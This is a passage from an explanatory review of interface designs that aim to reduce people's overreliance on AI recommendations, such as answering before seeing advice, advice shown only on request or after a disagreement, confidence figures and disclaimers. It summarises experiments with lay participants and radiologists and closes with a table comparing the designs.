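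The study cannot show whether reading the summary first made anyone's judgment worse, because no opinion of a dog leash or a camera was the correct one. People also had to read both the summary and the reviews. A doctor who reads a summary of a patient's record may never open the record, so it may not correct the doctor's first impression as the reviews did in the study.

### Independence and anchoring

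Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer. The anchor can be the system's recommendation or, if the doctor answers before seeing it, her own diagnosis. Anchoring on her own diagnosis helps her keep it if she has correctly identified heart failure and the system proposes pneumonia, but it can harm the patient if she is wrong and the system is right.

Answering before seeing the system's recommendation therefore helps most when people are good at the task and make different mistakes from the system. Fogliato and colleagues cite two experiments with lay people. Answering first slightly improved predictions in one and made no detectable difference in the other.

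In 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, at least some participants made the decision in stages, typically answering before they saw the advice. The results may therefore understate overreliance in workplaces where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

### Advice on request or only after a disagreement

A system can also withhold its recommendation until someone asks for help or makes a choice that conflicts with it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs. Lay people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a face-recognition model that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

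In the first experiment, 80 people could ask for the model's answer, and did so for 27% of the pairs. Overall, they were about as accurate as when the answer appeared automatically, but they were slightly less accurate when the model was right, because they often didn't ask. When they did ask, they followed the advice more often than when it appeared automatically. They probably asked when they were unsure, which is also when they were least able to recognise a mistake.

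In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the model's answer and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They asked for the score on 13% of the pairs, and on those pairs they agreed with the model less than usual. They seem to have asked because they already doubted the answer. The scores did not improve accuracy, perhaps because a single number gave people nothing to look for in the faces.

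In the third experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the model's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They switched to right advice 59% of the time and to wrong advice 16% of the time. They distinguished right advice from wrong much better than the people who judged hotel reviews in Schemmer's study. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the model's, but not significantly higher than with advice shown from the start.

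Like a critiquing system, this design gives no warning when the person and the model make the same mistake. People's first answers matched 26% of the model's wrong answers. The reported figures imply the following rates:

| | Final answer matched the model when it was wrong | Final answer differed from the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 28% | 6% |
| Advice only after a disagreement | 38% | 4% |

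Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance, and might suit passport control or healthcare. But in their third experiment, people who received delayed advice ended up agreeing with more of the model's mistakes and rejecting less of its good advice. Each person saw only about three wrong answers from the model with each design, so the figures for wrong advice are imprecise.

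### How sure the system is

A doctor could use a confidence figure to decide when to think harder. The figure is well calibrated if, for example, the system is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. A calibrated figure is useful only if the doctor can do better than the system in some of the cases where the reported confidence is low.

Suppose a system is right in 90% of 50 clear cases and 60% of 50 unclear ones, while a doctor working alone is right in 70% of both. If she always follows the system, she gets 75 cases right. If accurate confidence figures lead her to follow it in the clear cases and rely on herself in the unclear ones, she gets 80 right. If the figures are reversed, with high confidence in the unclear cases and low confidence in the clear ones, she follows the system only in the unclear cases and gets 65 right, fewer than the 70 she would have got alone.

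Even accurate confidence figures don't help if the doctor also finds the low-confidence cases difficult. If she is right in only 55% of them and the system is right more often, she should still follow the system, so the figures give her no reason to change any decision.

This may explain a result from Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), whose lay participants predicted strangers' incomes with a model's help. Confidence figures helped participants adjust their trust from case to case but did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people may need knowledge the model lacks to correct its errors. But in two online experiments by Marusich and colleagues (2024), people made better decisions with carefully calibrated uncertainty figures for each case than with predictions alone, and the benefit held across several ways of displaying them.

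In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure whenever the system was unsure made no significant difference. People can pay more attention to a simple label than to the number behind it. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who saw the advice immediately reported 48% of the findings that scored just above the 60% threshold for a flag, but only 20% of those just below it. A few points of confidence could hardly justify such a large gap, so the flag itself must have strongly influenced them.

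The scores are also easy to misread. Every flagged finding scored at least 60%, but only 52% of them were present. The researchers had warned the radiologists that the scores might not be true probabilities. A hospital would need to compare the scores with its own patients' outcomes before its doctors could treat them as probabilities.

### Warnings and questions

A disclaimer is the easiest design to add. Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025) tested one on 400 people who answered law-school admission questions or estimated quantities in images. Everyone answered, saw a language model's advice, and then answered again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer about relying on it, some had its uncertain parts highlighted, and some left out the explicit answer.

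These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. They seem to have made people warier of all advice without making them better at recognising mistakes. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

A question can direct attention to the case more precisely than a general warning. Jovchevski and colleagues argue for reflection machines, which question people about their decisions, and for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a recommendation. A reflection machine might ask the doctor what would explain the swollen ankles. A defeater might be that the system never received the blood results. The question could help a doctor who had not thought about the ankles. The defeater could help her too, as well as a doctor who had noticed the ankles but assumed the system was more likely to be right. Their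 argument is mainly philosophical, but Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

The effect of asking for reasons also depends on when the system does it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists could write down their reasons, or get a colleague's opinion, when they disagree with a high-confidence recommendation about a critical finding. This might stop them from carelessly dismissing good advice. But if only disagreement creates extra work, accepting the recommendation becomes easier than questioning it. A hospital worried about overreliance would do better to ask for reasons in some cases of agreement too.

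### Time pressure and habit

A 30-second wait would add half an hour to a radiologist's work on 60 images, and would have taken half the time the Patriot soldiers had. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used logic puzzles to test how time pressure changes the way people use different kinds of assistance. Some kinds were more useful under pressure than without it. People who tended to overrely on the system also used the assistance differently from people who did not.

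Under time pressure, following a system that is probably right can be sensible because it frees time for harder cases. A design that forces people to check recommendations may therefore work in an unhurried experiment but do harm in a busy emergency department, where extra time on one patient leaves less for others.

Prompts may also lose their effect as people get used to them. A doctor who must enter a diagnosis before seeing the recommendation could learn to type the first one that comes to mind. A constant reminder to verify did not help Skitka's students. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, too short to show whether forcing would still work after a month. Responses from Fogliato's radiologists suggest that attitudes change. The two groups differed by less than ten percentage points in how often they found the system useful in the first five images, and by 30 points in the last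 five.

### Adapting the prompt

One answer to both problems is to interrupt people less often. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, based on the system's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They suggest that people who enjoy it less might benefit from stricter designs and accept them more readily.

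Prompts that appear only when a system is uncertain will miss its confident mistakes, which may be the most dangerous. If the X-ray system wrongly reports 95% confidence in pneumonia, for example, no prompt will appear. The hospital could also base prompts on facts the system does not use, such as the patient's age or a conflicting blood test. It could add prompts in a few randomly chosen cases too, so that doctors do not learn to treat the absence of a prompt as a sign of safety.

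### How the designs compare

No design in this group has clearly made professionals more accurate. Raees and Papangelis reviewed a wider set of attempts to improve appropriate reliance and counted seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. The measured effects in the table below all come from lay participants, except the result for veterinary radiologists.

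| Design | Failure it addresses | Measured effect | Cost | Who was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, wait or ask (meals) | Accepting advice without thinking | Wrong ingredient choices followed fell from 64% to 48%; overall accuracy unchanged | Seems more complex; probably some right advice lost | 199 lay people |
| Partial explanation | Reading reasons passively | Less overreliance | More work for the user | Lay people |
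| Answer first (X-rays) | Anchoring on the system's answer | Flagged findings reported fell from 71% to 65%; overall accuracy about the same | System seems less useful; fewer second opinions on some disagreements | 19 veterinary radiologists |
| Summary after the evidence | Letting the summary set the first impression | Summary's influence fell from about 0.9 to 0.4 points out of 5 | People must read the evidence first | 278 lay people |
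| Advice on request | Seeing advice before thinking | No significant change in overall accuracy | People miss good advice they don't ask for | 80 lay people |
| Advice only after a disagreement | Anchoring on the system's answer | No significant change in overall accuracy | Shared mistakes pass without a warning | 86 lay people |
| Confidence figure | Not knowing when to doubt the system | Better-adjusted trust in one study; better decisions in another | Misleads people if badly calibrated | Lay people |
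| Disclaimer | Trusting the system too much in general | Less overreliance, but generally no better appropriate reliance | People may reject good advice | Lay people, from a study of 400 |
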